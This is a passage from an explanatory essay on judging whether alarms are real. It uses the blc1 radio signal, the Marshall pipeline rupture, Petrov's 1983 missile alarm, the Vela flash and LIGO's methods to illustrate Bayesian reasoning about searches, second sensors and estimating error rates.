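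Pointing the telescope at the star again did not help much. The team did so on three days in November 2020 and five days in 2021, the second time using the original receiver, schedule and time of day, and found nothing. That result would be expected if either a transmission had ended or the signal was intermittent interference. Earlier searches for alien signals had relied heavily on this check.

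By now the team had eliminated most of the usual explanations. They kept looking, though someone using the Sherlock Holmes strategy with a short list might have concluded that blc1 came from Proxima Centauri. They searched the same recording for other signals that appeared at the same time and drifted in proportion to their frequency. They found 111 besides blc1, all of which the software had already discarded because they also appeared when the telescope was pointing elsewhere. Of these, 36 looked strikingly like blc1 throughout the observation, and another 27 had the same pattern of drift in the opposite direction. Because they were not confined to the direction of Proxima Centauri, all 63 were human interference.

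The team also searched the rest of that week's observations and about 7,000 archived ones. It found five fainter signals that resembled blc1 and had almost the same frequency. Three were clearly interference, and one of those had appeared four days before blc1.

The resemblance could still be a coincidence, so the team looked for a mechanism. When two signals mix in an electronic circuit, they can create new ones at sums and differences of multiples of their frequencies, an effect called *intermodulation*. If the lookalikes had arisen this way, the gaps between them should be multiples of the frequencies of common electronic clocks, and many were. blc1 and three of the lookalikes were spaced at multiples of 2.000004 MHz.

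Two further tests carried more weight because interference predicted a specific result:

- In three groups of lookalikes, the ordinary signals gave way to mirror images at a certain frequency. If intermodulation was responsible, a strong, steady source of interference should lie near that point. The team found one at the predicted frequency for two of the groups. For the third it found only a very faint one, and suggested that another clock might have shifted the pattern.
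- Four of the fainter signals at blc1's frequency came from other days of the same week. When they were present, the team also detected power at the frequencies of blc1's three companions, and when they were absent, it did not. A transmitter four light years away has no reason to start and stop in time with interference around an Australian telescope.

The explanation still had to account for why blc1 disappeared whenever the telescope pointed away, which was what had made it interesting. Sheikh and colleagues attribute this to chance variation in the strength of the interference, which left blc1 weak at the right moments. The software had searched 26 hours of data across billions of channels, and it kept blc1 because it was missing from the other observations. Such timing would be a remarkable coincidence in a signal chosen at random, but it is much less surprising in one selected for it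 from what may have been hundreds of related signals.

The team concluded that blc1 was interference but never identified the devices responsible. It left that for later work because it was asking whether the signal came from Earth or another star. The paper appeared about two and a half years after the observation.

The decisive evidence was in parts of the recording far from 982 MHz, and much of it consisted of signals that the software had already rejected. Keeping only a small "postage stamp" of data around each interesting event reduces storage costs, but Sheikh and colleagues warn that this can discard the context that shows a signal to be interference.

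### The innocent explanation at Marshall

At 5:58 p.m. on 25 July 2010, an oil pipeline split open in a wetland at Marshall, Michigan, in the last minute of a planned shutdown. Its owner, Enbridge, ran it from a control room in Edmonton, Canada, where staff received alarms at once but did not learn of the rupture for more than 17 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed their decisions in *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012).

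Three alarms appeared almost together, one for an invalid pressure, one for low pressure at the Marshall pump station, and one for the station's automatic shutdown. Within five minutes, the leak-detection system, which compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it, raised its alarm for the largest imbalances.

The analyst responsible for that system blamed *column separation*, in which a pocket of vapour forms because liquid does not fill the pipe. This was a reasonable first guess, since the line had had three column separations in the previous twelve months, according to Inside Climate News' *Enbridge Restarted Ruptured Oil Pipeline —Twice*. Kuprewicz, a pipeline safety expert quoted in the article, says that 99 out of 100 such alarms are false. The leak alarm soon cleared, and the operators stopped worrying. But these alarms clear whenever a shutdown stops the flow, whether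 or not the pipe has ruptured.

The explanation could be tested, because pumping oil into a line with a vapour pocket should fill the pocket and restore the pressure. If the pressure did not recover within 10 minutes, Enbridge's procedures required the operator to shut the line down. The company had adopted this limit after a rupture in Minnesota in 1991. According to the NTSB, as quoted in The Tyee (2012), control-room staff in that accident attributed the alarms to column separation and instrument error, and kept pumping into the broken pipe for more than an hour.

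At 4:04 a.m. on 26 July, a new shift restarted the Marshall line. Twenty minutes later there was still almost no pressure beyond the Marshall station, but a shift supervisor and an analyst told the operator to continue. A colleague had found a draft procedure that allowed more time when column separation was known to be present, and another supervisor estimated that refilling the line would take about 20 minutes. The operator told a colleague at the receiving terminal that either the line had drained during the earlier shutdown or "I'm leaking." He shut the line down at 5:03. Oil had been entering at about 396,000 gallons an hour, but the terminal had received only 71,062 gallons.

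The staff then discussed whether the alarms indicated a leak or column separation. The analyst called the leak alarm "false" because the software was unreliable during column separation. This argument was circular, because it assumed column separation, which was in dispute, to dismiss the main evidence against it. A control-room manager agreed to a second restart. It lasted half an hour, and the pressure beyond Marshall never rose above 4 pounds per square inch.

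Column separation could not easily explain why so much oil had disappeared, or why an hour and a half of pumping had not restored the pressure. The location was also unusual, because vapour pockets usually form where a pipeline changes height. The land around Marshall was fairly flat, although there was a 100-foot rise about 13 miles downstream.

In the morning another operator looked back through the records and noticed how sharply the pressure at Marshall had dropped during the shutdown. A supervisor asked Enbridge's regional manager whether to send somebody to walk the line. The manager didn't think so. Nobody had phoned, he said, and if the line had ruptured, somebody would notice and smell it. That was a good prediction, but he didn't check it with the local emergency services. Residents had been calling 911 about a strong smell of gas or oil since 9:25 the previous evening, and firefighters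 had searched for the source without finding it. The manager approved a third restart. Before it began, a gas company employee rang the control room at 11:17 a.m. to report oil in a creek.

About 843,000 gallons of oil had escaped, and the NTSB attributes 81% of this to the two restarts. Believing the first alarm would not have prevented the rupture, but it would have kept roughly that share out of the wetland. About 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to crude oil, and by 2012 the clean-up had cost more than $767 million.

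The staff had good reason to favour an innocent explanation on the first evening, but they were wrong to keep it after its predictions had failed. Before accepting such an explanation, it helps to ask how often the same people would accept it if the danger were real. Suppose the odds are 99 to 1 that an alarm is spurious, and staff blame column separation for 90% of spurious alarms. If they would also blame it for 90% of ruptures, their diagnosis provides no evidence, and the odds remain 99 to 1. If a proper test reduced the figure for ruptures to 1%, the same diagnosis would raise the odds that the alarm is spurious to about 8,900 to 1.

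### What a failed search proves

Searches often find nothing. How much this should change the belief that an alarm is spurious depends on how likely the search was to find a spurious source if there was one. Suppose again that the odds are 99 to 1 for spurious, that the search finds 90% of spurious sources, and that it never turns up a harmless cause for a real alarm. Out of 100 such alarms, the search explains about 89 of the 99 spurious ones and leaves about 10 unexplained, along with the 1 real alarm. After a failed search, the odds are therefore still about 10 to 1 that the alarm is spurious.

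The danger has become much more likely, rising from 1% to about 9%, but it remains improbable. Other searches would change the result as follows:

| Share of spurious sources the search would find | Odds for spurious after finding none | Probability that the danger is real |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 50 to 1 | 2% |
| 90% | about 10 to 1 | 9% |
| 99% | about 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 99.9% | about 1 to 10 | 91% |

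"We looked and found no fault" can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, depending on how thorough the search was. With these starting odds, finding no fault makes the danger more likely than not only if the search would have found about 99% of spurious sources, and very few searches are that thorough.

The same calculation applies to the restarts at Marshall. If nine in ten harmless alarms of this kind would clear up within the time allowed, the first failed restart should have raised the chance of a rupture from 1% to about 9%. A second failure would have raised it to about 50%, if the second restart was an equally good test of the remaining harmless causes.

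A second search is often a weaker test than the first. A source that one search missed tends to be the kind that such searches miss, so repeating the search may add very little. A bench test, for example, finds faults that are present all the time. The chip that NORAD suspected in 1980 worked normally on the bench, but that is weak evidence against an intermittent fault, and repeating the test ten times would not make it much stronger. A different kind of search is usually more informative, as blc1's investigators found when they switched from studying the motion of possible transmitters to studying other signals in the recording.

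Estimating the 90% is difficult too. An investigator can count how many past spurious alarms the same checks would have explained, but this leaves out the alarms whose source nobody found, so the estimate will be too high. The investigator can avoid that problem by planting known faults and counting how many the searchers find, but only for the kinds of fault somebody thought to plant.

### When to stop

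Without a stopping rule, people tend to search until they find an answer they like. Suppose an alarm is real and an investigator tries ten innocent explanations, each with a 10% chance of seeming to fit by accident. The chance that at least one will seem to fit is about 65%. An explanation picked from a long list should therefore have to pass a new test that played no part in choosing it. The same applies to signs of danger found by repeatedly searching a large body of data.

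A workable rule, written down before the search begins, has three possible endings:

- Record the alarm as spurious when an ordinary cause has passed a test that a real danger would probably have failed, and when it accounts for every important feature of the alarm.
- Treat the danger as real when evidence that does not depend on the alarm establishes it, such as oil in a creek.
- Record the alarm as unresolved when the time limit expires, or when no remaining check could change what anyone would do or write down.

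The last condition can save a lot of work. If the odds are 10 to 1 for spurious and the next check would find only a tenth of the remaining sources, finding nothing lowers the odds to 9 to 1. So small a change is rarely worth a week's delay. But if somebody could settle whether the alarm is real by walking along a pipeline, stopping before that check would be a mistake.

Enbridge's 10-minute limit was a good stopping rule because it was definite and was a response to an accident in which staff had accepted the same explanation. A time limit should not depend on the explanation it is meant to test, but the draft procedure allowed extra time for *known* column separation. This weakened the limit, because the people who most needed it were those who only thought they knew the cause.

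Innocent explanations should be tested as thoroughly as alarming ones. An innocent explanation may start out much more probable, but the calculation already includes that advantage, so it is no reason to skip the test. Whoever proposes either kind should say what observation would count against it. For blc1, "it must be interference" was as uninformative as "it must be aliens" until the team worked out which other signals an interfering clock would produce.

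Finding a genuine fault does not rule out danger, because both can be present at once. Hart and Goldwater worried about this after the false alarms of 1980, and asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack that followed a burst of stray data. At Marshall, the analyst on duty during the first restart found that the leak-detection software was set up incorrectly because workers had closed the valves at another pumping station for an inspection. He thought this might have added to the signs of column separation. He was probably right about the software, but the pipe also had a split more than six feet long.

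## Weighing a second sensor and its silence

Even when an inspection finds nothing wrong with a detector, some doubt remains, which a second detector can sometimes remove. If the fire crew's meter also shows carbon monoxide, solvent on the home alarm's sensor cannot explain both readings, because it cannot affect the meter. The agreement is weaker evidence if something else could have misled both instruments.

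Suppose two detectors each give a false alarm in one harmless case in 1,000. Their errors are *independent* if, when there is no danger, a false alarm from one does not change the chance of a false alarm from the other. If they are independent, both will go off in one harmless case in a million.

Now suppose that 5% of the first detector's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second, such as a vapour that both sensors react to. In a million harmless cases, the first detector gives 1,000 false alarms. The second also goes off in 50 of those cases because of the shared cause, and in about one of the other 950 by chance. Both therefore give a false alarm together about 51 times in a million, roughly fifty times as often as independent detectors would.

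| Share of the first detector's errors with a shared cause | Joint errors in a million harmless cases | Factor by which the second alarm raises the odds of danger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 900 |
| 1% | 11 | 82 |
| 5% | 51 | 18 |
| 20% | 201 | 4.5 |

The last column assumes that the second detector catches 90% of the real dangers that the first one catches. Improving the second detector soon stops helping, and removing the cause of the shared errors would help much more. With 5% of errors shared, even a second detector that never erred on its own would reduce the joint errors only from 51 to 50, and its alarm could raise the odds at most twentyfold.

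The warning officer started from a one-in-a-million chance of an attack, and one strong alarm raised it to only 0.09%. A second alarm of the same strength raises it to about 45% if its errors are independent of the first's, but to only about 1.6% if 5% of the errors have a shared cause.

Finding shared causes requires tracing both detectors back to whatever they have in common, such as a power supply, a communications line, the weather or, as in November 1979, test data that reaches every screen. A person can also be a shared cause if they read the second instrument after hearing what the first one showed. The share of errors with a common cause is hard to measure because joint errors are rare. Methods that estimate error rates by comparing several imperfect detectors also rely on an assumption about that share.

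### The two-sensor rule for missile warning

To guard against a single cause fooling both sensors, American missile-warning officers follow a rule called *dual phenomenology*, under which two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics should agree before an attack is treated as confirmed. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and ground radars detect radio waves that bounce off the missile. Sunlight on a cloud can resemble exhaust, but it doesn't produce a radar echo. Radars also have false alarms. *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* (Sweeney, 2022) recounts how echoes from the rising moon set off a false warning of a large Soviet attack at an American radar in Greenland in October 1960. A satellite looking for hot exhaust would not have produced that false warning.

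The rule protects only against errors in the sensors, so it could not have stopped the false messages of June 1980, which arose downstream of the sensors. The rule also misses more real attacks than relying on one sensor would. If each sensor detects 90% of attacks and their misses are independent, only 81% of attacks are detected by both.

The larger drawback of waiting for a second sensor is the lost time. According to Forden and colleagues, American satellites detect a land-based missile about a minute into its flight of 25 or 30 minutes. The Soviet Union's radars could not detect an American missile until it rose above the horizon, which left at most about 15 minutes of warning. The Soviet satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. A commander who waited for radar to confirm a satellite alarm would therefore lose about half of the warning time.

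Missiles from submarines might leave no time to spare. Forden and colleagues calculated that missiles fired from the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than 10 minutes after Russian radars first detected them. In 1995 Russia had neither radars nor satellites covering one approach from the Pacific, so an attack from there could never have satisfied the rule.

### What silence is worth

Often the second sensor shows nothing. Let *d* be the probability that it would have gone off if the danger were real, and *f* the probability that it would have gone off falsely. It then stays silent with probability 1 − *d* if the danger is real and 1 − *f* if it is not, so its silence multiplies the odds of danger by

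(1 − *d*) / (1 − *f*)

When *d* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.01, this comes to about 0.1, so the odds fall tenfold. If *d* is 0 instead, it comes to about 1.01, and silence barely changes the odds. The value of *f* hardly matters as long as it is small.

*d* should be the probability that this sensor would have responded to this particular danger by now. A sensor's average sensitivity is the wrong figure if the sensor is pointing elsewhere, something blocks its view or the danger has not yet come within range.

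A sensor's silence can therefore be strong evidence against one danger but no evidence against another. On 25 January 1995, Russian radars picked up a rocket rising from an island off Norway. It was carrying instruments to study the Northern Lights, but on radar it looked like a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. A single missile flying away from Russia was hardly an attack, but a nuclear explosion high on its path could have blinded the radars just before a larger attack arrived from the United States.

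Russian satellites were watching the American missile fields at the time and showed no launches. Forden and colleagues think this persuaded Russia's leaders that no land-based missiles were coming. *d* was high for those missiles but close to zero for Tridents, because the satellites could not see the oceans from which submarines would fire them. That gap in coverage may explain why the Russians reportedly tracked the rocket for about 10 minutes before ending the alert. Russia has never released an official account, so this is an inference from what its equipment could detect.

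### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow. A Soviet satellite had reported the launch of an American missile, and it soon reported four more. The officer in command, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was responsible for checking such warnings before they went to the main warning centre, and he decided this one was false. According to a note added to a magazine reprint of Forden, Podvig and Postol (2001), *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*, he took less than five minutes and decided largely on a guess.

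All five launch reports came from the same satellite, so they were not five independent pieces of evidence. Whatever caused the first false report could easily have caused the next four.

Petrov's best-known reason was that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. He expected a real American attack to be massive, since a small one would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service that year and which he knew had flaws. And he described "a funny feeling in my gut".

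Accounts differ on whether the radars gave him another reason. Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016) lists the lack of a radar detection among his reasons for doubt, but adds that the radars would not have picked up the missiles until minutes later. Todd DePastino, writing for the Veterans Breakfast Club, also mentions that the radars could not corroborate the satellite's report, and explains that they detected missiles only after they came over the horizon.

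If a missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to arrive and radar gives at most 15 minutes' warning, radar could not have detected an attack in the first 10 to 15 minutes. *d* was still zero when Petrov made up his mind, so he would have seen clear radar screens even during a real attack. Twenty minutes after the first report, with *d* at 0.9, clear screens would have been strong evidence and cut the odds of an attack tenfold. Sweeney writes that Petrov relaxed only after about 23 minutes, when the missiles should already have landed.

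The argument from the number of missiles was much better. Suppose an officer expects a real attack to show as few as five missiles one time in 100, and a faulty system to show that few half the time. Seeing only five then divides the odds of an attack by 50. In the earlier example, a single alarm raised the probability of an attack to 11%, and this argument would lower it to about 0.25%.

But it depends on knowing how the enemy would attack. If one real attack in five would begin with a few missiles, perhaps to blind the radars, the probability would be about 5%. The Russian officers of 1995 apparently had to consider such an opening attack, with a single missile. Petrov's assumption was reasonable, but he had no way to test it that night.

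His distrust of the new system was legitimate because he had it before the alarm, so he was not inventing a fault to explain away a report he disliked.

The later explanation is that the satellite mistook sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches. The Soviet satellites viewed the American missile fields from a very low angle, so that a rising missile would appear against black space instead of sunlit ground. That night the satellite, the Malmstrom missile base in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line. High clouds above Malmstrom could have reflected sunlight toward the satellite, and the number of apparent launches would have grown as more clouds caught the light.

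Forden and colleagues call the sunlight explanation a guess, though they point out that the Soviet Union seems to have added a backup satellite the following year, with a different view of the missile fields. Sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once. Sweeney, citing *The Washington Post*, reports more firmly that an investigation traced the alarm to reflected sunlight. The backup used the same physics as the first satellites, so sensors that don't share one cause of error can still share others.

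Petrov knew none of this when he decided, so it cannot count in favour of his reasoning. The fact that no missiles arrived cannot either. If five real missiles had been in the air, he would have seen the same five reports and the same clear radar screens, and would presumably have reached the same conclusion. Given what he knew, he was right to think an attack improbable, but the evidence did not justify certainty.

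### The Vela flash of 22 September 1979

Petrov had his answer within half an hour. A flash that an American satellite recorded four years earlier still has no agreed explanation.

At 00:53 Universal Time on 22 September 1979, two light sensors on the satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash from somewhere over the South Atlantic or southern Indian Ocean. Engineers had designed the sensors to detect secret nuclear tests. A nuclear explosion in the air produces a distinctive double flash because its fireball shines brightly, dims as the shock wave around it becomes opaque, then brightens again as the shock wave thins. The second pulse lasts about 100 times as long as the first.

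*New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) reports that in October 1979 a group of scientists sponsored by the CIA found the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion. The White House then appointed a panel of eight scientists under Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel concluded in May 1980 that the signal was "probably not from a nuclear explosion". One member said that they had begun with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an explosion and ended at 4 to 1 against. That change corresponds to evidence with a likelihood ratio of 16 against an explosion.

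The panel's main reason was a disagreement between the two sensors. They were about 30 centimetres apart, so a distant flash should have affected them in the same way, except for a known difference in sensitivity. The panel compared their readings with those from 12 earlier nuclear explosions. The first pulse matched the earlier pattern, but during the second pulse one sensor recorded more light than it should have, which suggested a source close to the satellite. The panel proposed that a tiny meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked off debris that reflected sunlight into the sensors. It also pointed to about a hundred other unexplained signals recorded by Vela satellites, which analysts called the "zoo".

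Wright and De Geer reopened the question in 2017 in *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*. They think the ageing satellite caused the disagreement. Once a flash triggered the sensors, the electronics stopped removing background light, such as sunlight reflected from the Earth. In earlier explosions, this light usually distorted the readings after about 100 milliseconds, and the panel left the distorted parts out of its comparison. But in tests after the 1979 flash, the distortion sometimes began after 10 or 20 milliseconds, and once after only 2. The second pulse peaked at about 53 milliseconds, so background light could have affected it.

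Nobody could check this against a recent explosion, because a memory fault erased the second half of every explosion record on Vela 6911 between July 1972 and March 1978. The panel's report did not mention the fault.

The meteoroid explanation has difficulties too. The panel never worked it out in detail. Wright and De Geer argue that only 6 of the satellite's 24 solar panels were in a position to send debris promptly in front of the sensors, and that most of the debris from those 6 would have flown away from the sensors. In the zoo records they could find, no signal had a first pulse that looked like a nuclear explosion's on both sensors.

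However, one of their calculations is wrong. Of 83 zoo signals, about 39 were faint enough to be comparable with the 1979 flash, and 3 lasted longer than 100 milliseconds. Wright and De Geer multiply the two shares to get 0.017 and conclude that both features should occur together once in about 5,000 signals. But 0.017 is already the probability that a single signal has both features, or about 1 in 59, so one such signal among 83 would be no surprise. The multiplication also assumes that brightness and duration are independent. The shape of the first pulse is much better evidence against the panel's explanation.

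Other satellites recorded nothing. Two more Vela satellites were working at the time, and two early-warning satellites with similar light sensors covered part of the same area. The usual explanation is that the flash was outside their view or that cloud hid it. If so, *d* was low and their silence means little. But cloud is an easy excuse to make afterwards, and it would have had to hide the flash from the early-warning satellites but not from Vela 6911. Patchy cloud could do that, since the satellites looked from different directions. A proper estimate of *d* would require the weather and the exact location, but the location is uncertain by thousands of kilometres because the sensor meant to pinpoint the flash did not trigger.

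### Sound, upper atmosphere and sheep

Other evidence had to come from instruments independent of the satellite. In *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*, the second part of the study, De Geer and Wright (2018) review what investigators found.

The strongest candidate is a sharp pulse that underwater microphones near Ascension Island picked up at 02:43. The US Naval Research Laboratory estimated that it had travelled about 10,000 kilometres. Sound takes about 111 minutes to cover that distance in seawater, so the pulse began within a minute or so of the flash. It came from the south-south-west, but the suspected test site, near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands, lies to the south-east. De Geer and Wright suggest that the sound reached Ascension after reflecting off an undersea ridge, and that underwater mountains weakened the direct signal.

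The panel and the laboratory described this evidence very differently. The panel called the signals weak and counted 176 above the background in 156 hours. At that rate, any ten-minute period has about a 17% chance of containing one by accident. The laboratory called its signal more than 300 times as strong as the noise. It searched the 30 days before the signal and the 30 days after, and found no other with the same strength, duration and frequencies on all three microphones. By the rule of succession, the chance of an accidental match in a given ten-minute period is about 1 in 8,600.

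Take the panel's final odds of 4 to 1 against an explosion, and suppose for the example that they do not already include the sound. Suppose also that a real test would produce such a signal half the time. The result depends on which estimate of an accidental match is right:

| Chance of an accidental match | Probability of an explosion after the sound |
|---|---|
| 17%, from the panel's count | 42% |
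| 5%, allowing for other mistakes | 71% |
| 1 in 8,600, from the laboratory's search | 99.9% |

The laboratory's figure is probably too favourable. It seems to have chosen the features it searched for partly from the signal itself, and almost any sound is unique if described in enough detail. Its analysts also knew when the flash had occurred. The middle row uses a 5% chance that they would have found a match anyway, which removes most of the apparent certainty.

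De Geer and Wright think that the panel and the laboratory may have used different data. The panel may have relied on a second listening station in Newfoundland, which also recorded a signal but was probably in noisier water. Or the panel may have examined the weaker direct signal at Ascension while the laboratory examined the echo.

The evidence from the upper atmosphere is weaker. The Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico detected a disturbance in the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the atmosphere, with a speed and direction that fit the flash. The odds of this happening by chance were about 1 in 50. The Arecibo scientists never claimed a definite link, and the Naval Research Laboratory rejected one. A Japanese station in Antarctica recorded an aurora brightening within seconds of the flash. Each coincidence is suggestive, but investigators searched many records for anything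 unusual that night, and a search that broad is quite likely to turn up a 1-in-50 coincidence.

The radioactive evidence came from sheep. Iodine-131, which nuclear explosions produce, collects in the thyroid glands of grazing animals and loses half its radioactivity every eight days. Lester Van Middlesworth of the University of Tennessee had long measured it in glands from a slaughterhouse in Melbourne. At first he thought the samples from October and November 1979 contained none. When he measured them again in February 1980, the faint signal in his first measurements had disappeared, as it should if it came from iodine-131, and he changed his mind.

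Three scientists then disagreed about how far the original signal stood above the background. Van Middlesworth put it at 6 standard deviations, Keith Marlow of the Naval Research Laboratory at 5 and Harald Beck of a Department of Energy laboratory at 1. They differed partly over which background measurements to subtract. In February 1981 they agreed on 3.1. Random variation alone would produce a peak that high about once in 1,000 measurements, so iodine was probably present. That does not establish its source, but De Geer and Wright considered civilian sources and rejected them. A weather analysis also indicated that a cloud from the suspected site could have reached south-eastern Australia on 26 September, when rain fell on grazing land.

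Again, other detectors did not confirm the finding. Australia's air-monitoring network found no iodine-131, although De Geer and Wright argue that the amount in the sheep was compatible with the network detecting none. A New Zealand institute reported that rainwater showed signs of an explosion, but *The South Atlantic Event*, a declassified American government note, records that further tests cast considerable doubt on that result.

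### Why the two sides disagree

The Ruina panel judged the supporting evidence piece by piece and found all of it ambiguous or no stronger than noise. Panel member Luis Alvarez later wrote that they had quickly rejected the sheep, the sound and the ionospheric data. Yet three independent pieces of evidence, each five times as likely after an explosion as without one, together multiply the odds of an explosion by 125. Judging each piece alone misses this combined effect, though it makes sense if a single piece has to prove the case.

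De Geer and Wright combine the evidence in this way. Their best argument is that a meteoroid hitting a satellite cannot make a noise in the Atlantic or put iodine into a sheep. If the panel was right about the flash, the other signals need separate explanations that happen to fit the same time and region. But the signals fit partly because investigators looked for ones that matched the flash and paid less attention to those that didn't. Knowing about the flash could therefore have led to errors across all the evidence, even though the instruments had nothing in common.

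The panel counted the mismatch between the light sensors against the nuclear explanation, while Wright and De Geer attribute it to an instrument fault. Their account also needs poor coverage or cloud to explain the satellites that detected nothing, and an undersea reflection to explain the direction of the sound. None of these assumptions is far-fetched, but needing each one makes the full set of observations less probable, even if there was an explosion. The panel's alternative can't be tested in a similar way, but only because nobody has specified it well enough to calculate what it predicts.

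On the published evidence, an explosion seems more likely than not, mainly because no other known cause produces that first pulse. The sound could greatly strengthen the case or remove one of its main supports, but the laboratory's 300-page analysis was still secret in 2018. That year Science & Global Security's *Editor's Note* called for the release of all the records and a joint international review.

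## Estimating error rates without known answers

The argument over the Vela flash would have been much shorter if anyone had known how often the satellite recorded a convincing double flash without an explosion. The usual laboratory tests of an error rate need cases with known answers, and there are none for a danger that nobody has ever confirmed.

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, calls this problem the *experimenter's regress*. A physicist can show that a new kind of detector works by getting correct results from it, but built it to find out what the correct results are. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, explains that the reasoning is circular because an instrument counts as good if it gives good results, and the results count as good if they come from a good instrument. Collins argued that calibration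 alone cannot break this circle, and that scientists break it by reaching agreement for reasons mostly outside the experiment.

His main example was Joseph Weber, an American physicist who announced in 1969 that he had detected gravitational waves, the ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Weber's detectors were large aluminium cylinders that should have vibrated very slightly when a wave passed. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. They took this as evidence against Weber, but he could answer that their detectors were not good enough. Nobody could settle the matter by checking which detectors were right, because that required knowing whether the waves were there.

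### Calibration and planted signals

Allan Franklin replied that calibration breaks the circle. Weber's critics used an electric force to send pulses of known energy into their cylinders, then checked whether they could find the pulses in the output. This let them measure how well a detector responded, whether or not any gravitational waves were arriving. Weber's method of analysing the data was worse at finding these pulses than the method most of his critics used. He answered that real waves might not look like the pulses. Some critics then tried his method on their own data and still found no sign of gravitational waves.

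Collins thought that Weber had conceded too much. According to a page on Collins's research at Cardiff University, Weber could have held out longer by refusing to accept electrical pulses as a substitute for gravitational waves. He could even have rejected tests in which the gravity of a nearby moving mass made the cylinder vibrate, because that pull is not a wave from deep space.

Calibration measures how a detector responds to a test signal, and applying the result to real signals assumes that they would produce a similar response. Physicists can state that assumption and partly test it by varying the test pulses. Anyone who rejects every test signal should say how the real signal differs and what test would be fair, because otherwise no result could count against the detector.

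LIGO is a pair of American gravitational-wave detectors that use lasers to measure tiny changes in the distance between mirrors. As a further form of calibration, a few members of the project occasionally moved the mirrors as a gravitational wave would, without telling the people who analysed the data. In September 2010 they planted a signal that their colleagues found, studied for months and wrote up as a discovery before learning the following March that it was a test.

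Secrecy matters because detection depends partly on the analysts. If they know that a signal is coming, they will look harder for it, and their success rate will overstate how well they do on ordinary days. A secret test also covers the software, the analysts' arguments and their temptation to explain a signal away. It does not test whether a gravitational wave would move the mirrors, which still rests on theory.

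Planted signals mainly measure sensitivity and, like planted faults, cover only the kinds that somebody thought of. Estimates from a small number of them are very uncertain. If analysts find 18 out of 20, Bayes's calculation for unknown chances gives a 95% probability that their true success rate is between about 70% and 97%. Measuring the false-positive rate requires planted harmless cases, and thousands of them if false alarms are rare. Even 3,000 harmless cases with no alarms show only that the rate is probably below 1 in 1,000.

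Planting test signals can also cause confusion, because any alarm may then be a test. When LIGO recorded its first real signal in 2015, some of its scientists assumed that a colleague had planted it. Such confusion can be much worse in a system that people act on within minutes, as it was when test data appeared on NORAD's screens in 1979. Whoever plants signals needs a secure record of them that someone can consult immediately.

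### Shifting one detector's clock

Weber's critics also pointed out, Nautilus recounts, that he had claimed coincidences between two sets of data that he believed were simultaneous but were actually recorded four hours apart. A gravitational wave crosses the Earth in a fraction of a second, so these coincidences could only be accidents or products of the analysis. This argument did not depend on what a real wave looks like. By 1975 most physicists had concluded that his claim was unsubstantiated.

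LIGO uses the same reasoning. Its two detectors are about 3,000 kilometres apart, so a gravitational wave reaches both within about 10 milliseconds. If analysts shift one detector's data in time by much more than that, no single wave can produce a coincidence between the two detectors, so any coincidences that remain are false. The analysts count these to learn how often noise alone imitates a signal, even if they have never seen a confirmed one.

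They can repeat this with a different shift each time. 16 days of data allow nearly 14 million shifts in steps of a tenth of a second. Each shift gives another 16 days of noise, for a total of roughly 600,000 years.

On 14 September 2015, both detectors recorded a strong signal that *The Rate of Binary Black Hole Mergers Inferred from Advanced LIGO Observations* (2016) attributes to the merger of two black holes, about 36 and 29 times as massive as the Sun. The analysts found no accidental coincidence as strong in 608,000 years of shifted data, which gave an upper limit of one false alarm per 608,000 years. They had searched for three classes of signal, any of which could have produced a false alarm, so they multiplied this limit by three. *GW150914* (2016) therefore puts the false-alarm rate at less than once in about 200,000 years. The chance of such an accident during the 16 days was less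 than about 1 in 5 million.

This is a limit, since the analysts never saw noise produce anything so strong. With three times as much data, *Binary Black Hole Mergers in the first Advanced LIGO Observing Run* (2016) lowered it to 6 in 10 million per year, or less than once in about 1.7 million years. Tripling the data helps about ninefold because it allows three times as many shifts, each three times as long. (The analysts also changed how they grouped the signals, so the improvement does not come out at exactly nine.)

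By Bayes' rule, even someone who first put the chance of a wave this strong arriving in those 16 days at 1 in 1,000 should have ended up with odds of about 5,000 to 1 that one had arrived.

Time shifts give a valid error rate only if the noise in the two detectors is independent. If a magnetic disturbance affected both at the same moment, shifting the clock would mean the two recordings of it no longer coincided, and it would drop out of the noise estimate just as a real wave does. The method therefore measures accidental coincidences but misses any error with a shared cause, including a planted signal. Physicists have to look for such causes separately, with magnetometers, seismometers and records of who had access to the equipment.

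The noise must also be similar throughout. If one detector had a bad hour, most shifts would pair that hour with quiet ones, so the average would be a poor measure of how likely a chance coincidence was during the bad hour. The shifted data also still contain the real signal, once in each detector, which makes the estimate more cautious. *GW150914* shows that chance pairings of this signal with noise account for the strongest false coincidences.

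### Two tests and two herds

Time shifts require two detectors and a brief event, so they don't work for veterinary blood tests, because an infected cow stays infected. Every available blood test is also sometimes wrong. In 1980 the statisticians Hui and Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without knowing which animals are infected.

Suppose that a vet gives tests A and B to 1,000 cattle in a hill herd and 1,000 in a valley herd, with these results:

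| | Both positive | Only A positive | Only B positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill herd | 81 | 99 | 89 | 731 |
| Valley herd | 365 | 135 | 85 | 415 |

The four counts for a herd must add up to 1,000, so only three of them are free to vary, and two herds supply six independent quantities. There are also six unknowns: the share of infected animals in each herd, and the sensitivity and false-positive rate of each test. If the errors of the two tests are independent, each count gives an equation. With *p* for the share infected, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate, the share of animals positive on both tests is

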